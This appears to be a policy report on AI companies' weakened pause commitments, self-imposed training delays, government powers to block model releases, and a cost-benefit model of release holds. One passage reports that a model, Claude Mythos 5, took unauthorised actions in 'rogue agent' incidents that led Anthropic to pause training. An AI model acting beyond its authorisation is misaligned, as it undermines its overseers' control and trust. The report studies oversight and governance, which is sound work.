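In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It argued that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its current commitments depend on the situation.

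| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
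| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race against a careless competitor, when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to continue. In that case, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that US frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so the first situation may also be rare.

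Whether the promises to delay apply also depends on the definition of "highly capable." A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's November estimate that some of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests that the company may be close to this threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the definition to exclude a case where AI tools make research much faster but overall progress is steady or slowing. It had a reason for this, since steady progress might not lead to runaway acceleration, but the change also makes the promises less likely to apply.

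In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind had warned in February that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

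The shared rationale for these exceptions is that one company's restraint prevents less harm if another company already offers the same dangerous ability. But the exceptions could also let one careless release weaken safeguards at several companies. Companies would also be judging their competitors' models with limited information and a financial interest in the answer.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic's new policy contained "no commitments, only statements of intent". This goes too far, because the policy does commit the company to publish regular risk reports and to commission a review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report. But these are mostly commitments to explain and document decisions, and they leave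 the company free to proceed.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023. A company that rewrites a threshold as its models reach it has an opportunity to lower the standard. But OpenAI said it aimed to extend its safeguards across all of training, so the new rules could be stricter.

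### Delays that companies imposed on themselves

Companies have delayed training even when their frameworks did not clearly require it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many tasks involving the Astra model were waiting for more secure computer systems.

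Anthropic also paused some training that summer. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security goals before returning to its usual job.

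On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

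Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Amodei suggested that a law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

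The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would slow the development of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these median estimates:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up as progress accelerates | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
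| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |

The training delay has a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods. A waiting period slows that research because researchers can't yet use the best tool for it. The estimates for waiting periods are very uncertain, and the one for 60 to 90 days rests on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland also thinks the 2-to-3-day figure is slightly too low.

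Anthropic delayed the training run mainly to put security measures in place before the model existed. Six weeks could be enough to fix a serious security weakness, even if so short a delay hardly changed when dangerous AI arrived. The public would need to know what Anthropic fixed in that time to judge whether the delay worked.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He calls it optimistic to assume that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, and even then the six waits would add only 12 weeks. Lifland is more positive, partly because Anthropic would practice a method that regulators might later require, though Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

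### What governments can order now

The US government cannot block a release under its testing agreements or the executive order of June 2026. It has used other laws instead, such as export controls, which it imposed on Anthropic's models that month. Congress designed these controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign users, so they do not specify in advance what safety evidence a company would need to release a model.

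The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more specific powers, which it has been able to exercise through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission can also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

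The AI Office can first discuss the problem with the company. If the company offers to fix it, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Otherwise, the company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, unless the case is urgent. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts and risks a fine if it disobeys.

A company can launch a model without the Commission's permission, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the Commission acts. The Commission might get some warning, because the company must notify it when training passes the computing threshold. An order to withdraw a model applies only to the EU market, so the company could keep selling the model elsewhere, though it would have to explain to customers why Europe had banned it. The order also cannot recall open weights that people have already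 downloaded.

### Three bills in Congress

The three US proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but according to Hashim and colleagues, they differ in how the government would become involved.

| Proposal | When the government could intervene | Safety standards |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | When it considers a model dangerous | No binding federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Before every release of an advanced model, which would need approval | The regulator would have to decide what is safe enough to approve |
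| SAFE AI Act (draft) | During development as well, with government evaluators inside the companies and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Set by the government |

A power to block only releases would not cover internal models such as the prototype in the Hugging Face attack. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well, through "a well-defined administrative process" that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Details of that process, such as the standard of proof, the time limit and the right of appeal, could matter as much as the power itself.

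#### Standard of proof

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement resembles the existing US rule for new drugs, which a company can't sell until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are safe and effective. A power to block only models that the government considers dangerous would be closer to the US rule for large mergers. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, but the government has to persuade a court if it wants to block the merger.

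Who bears the burden of proof would matter a great deal for AI because the evidence is often inconclusive. If evaluators cannot tell whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability, the company can release it when the government has to prove danger, but not when the company has to prove safety. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring the company to prove safety only when a model shows a large jump in capability, and requiring the government to prove danger for minor updates.

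Lifland supports a blocking power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on how much computing power companies can use for AI research. A regulator could enforce this without deciding whether any particular model was safe, though the limit would slow harmless research too.

#### Time limits

A regulator without a deadline could block a model by failing to decide. Drug trials offer a useful precedent, since a company can normally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after submitting its plans unless the FDA orders a hold. A similar rule for AI would force the regulator to decide and give reasons. But the review period should begin only when evaluators have the access they need. Otherwise, a company could hand over the model late and wait for the deadline to pass.

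#### Appeals

A company would need a fast appeal, because a model could lose its commercial value during a year-long court case. A small panel with technical expertise could hear the evidence in confidence and rule within a few weeks, and a court could correct any legal errors.

The law would also have to settle whether the company could release the model during the appeal. Keeping the hold would delay a company that might win, while lifting it would expose the public to a model that might later be ruled unfit for release. The law could reasonably keep the hold on an open-weight model, whose release can't be reversed, but let a company offer a closed model to a limited number of users in the meantime.

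### When a hold is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when delaying a release makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious defect, *q* the chance that the hold finds and fixes it, and *L* the loss avoided by fixing it. If the hold lasts *D* days and each day costs *c*, it pays when:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *D* × *c*

Suppose a 30-day hold on a release costs $20 million a day, or about 15% of the daily revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year. If the model has a 2% chance of a serious defect and the hold has a 50% chance of finding and fixing it, the hold has a 1% chance of preventing the resulting loss. The hold costs $600 million in total, so it pays for itself only if that loss would exceed $60 billion.

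A hold on these terms would not be worth its cost if it could prevent only an attack the size of NotPetya, a destructive computer attack in 2017 that the White House estimated caused about $10 billion in damage. It could be worth it if the defect might contribute to a pandemic, which could cost trillions of dollars and many lives.

The required loss rises quickly as the hold becomes less effective.

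| Chance that the hold finds and fixes the defect (*q*) | Loss needed to justify the hold |
|---|---|
| 90% | $33 billion |
| 50% | $60 billion |
| 20% | $150 billion |
| 5% | $600 billion |
| 1% | $3 trillion |

A hold is therefore worth little unless evaluators have good access. Suppose evaluators with a safeguards-off version, internal logs and help from staff have an 80% chance of finding the defect, and the company has a 60% chance of fixing it in time. Then *q* is 48%. If the evaluators have only a chat window and a 10% chance of finding the defect, *q* falls to 6% and the required loss rises from about $63 billion to $500 billion, because the delay costs the same in both cases. A regulator that could stop a release but not demand access or repairs would often impose the cost of a hold without much of the benefit.

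The regulator can also use this calculation to help decide how long a hold should last. Suppose the first 10 days give a 40% chance of finding and fixing the defect, and another 20 days raise it to 50%. The first 10 days are worth their cost if the potential loss exceeds $25 billion. The next 20 days cost twice as much and add only 10 percentage points, so they are worth their cost only if the potential loss exceeds $200 billion. The regulator could start with a short hold and extend it only if the early tests found something worrying.

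A company might release a model even when holding it back would benefit society. Suppose a defect in the model would cause $100 billion of damage, of which the company expects to bear only $10 billion, through lawsuits and lost business. A hold with a 1% chance of preventing the damage is worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the company. If the hold costs less than $1 billion but well over $100 million, it is worthwhile for society but not for the company. This is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company, even if its leaders are honest and well informed.

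The hold also prevents less harm if the company could quickly withdraw the model after release, because it prevents only the damage that would occur before then. A hold on an open-weight model might prevent all of the damage, because the company can't withdraw released weights. Nobody can measure *p* or *L* precisely for a new frontier model, so the calculation is more useful for comparing kinds of hold than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

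### Objections to a blocking power

#### Lost benefits

A delay also affects people who would have used the model. Doctors and scientists would have to wait for a better tool, and security teams for help finding software flaws. These losses should be counted too, so the total loss from each day of delay could be much larger than the company's lost revenue. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public tends to blame them for harm from a model they approved and rarely notices the benefits they delayed.

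A partial release can reduce these losses. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, and a regulator could allow similar limited access while it investigated a model. Making the hold expire unless the regulator justified an extension would also discourage needless delays.

#### Competition with China and among US companies

Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 30-day hold stopped all development, it would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. A hold on release alone would use up less, because the company could keep working on its next model, though it would have less revenue to fund it.

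Lifland agrees that China limits what the US can do alone but draws a different conclusion. He thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US was serious about negotiating. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the US could without losing to China. If he is right, 30-day holds could catch particular defects but would not make the overall risks very small.

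Competition among US companies is a much weaker objection to a law, because a law could hold every company to the same rule. The companies' reasons for weakening their promises support such a law. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause because it could not make its competitors pause as well. It now writes that third parties overseeing all relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its safety recommendations. In September it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Companies that agreed privately to slow down might violate competition law, so they may need the government's help to slow down together.

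#### Weak expertise

To judge a frontier model, a regulator needs people who understand it. CAISSI, the most likely starting point for a US regulator, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. In the example above, a hold would cost $10 million in half a day. Giving such a small agency the power to block releases, but no more staff, could cause long delays and poor decisions.

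Congress could increase the budget, which would cost little compared with badly run holds. The government could also have licensed private evaluators do part of the testing, as Amodei proposes. Officials would still need enough expertise to notice when a private evaluator was wrong.

#### Political misuse

A government could use a blocking power to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favoured. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

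The change may have begun months earlier. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that about six months before, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly. One was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office was behind the request to let the US test new models before Britain. The administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser.

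None of these reports shows that anyone changed a finding for political reasons. A White House official told The Information that coordination had been a problem, which could be a legitimate reason for the move. But the centre has also stopped publishing its reports, so it would be hard for outsiders to notice if someone changed a finding. Congress asked about this in August. If the centre could block a release, a company could not tell whether the order came from the centre's technical staff or from the president's office.

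The government can already use export controls and informal requests, which give companies fewer protections, so withholding a formal blocking power would not remove this danger. A law could require the regulator to act only on specified risks, publish as much of its reasoning as security allowed and defend its decision before an independent appeal panel. The regulator's head could serve a fixed term, with limits on the president's power to dismiss them, though US courts have become less willing to uphold such limits. The law could also require the regulator to record its technical staff's recommendation before any political official saw it, so that the panel could check whether the final decision departed from the evidence.
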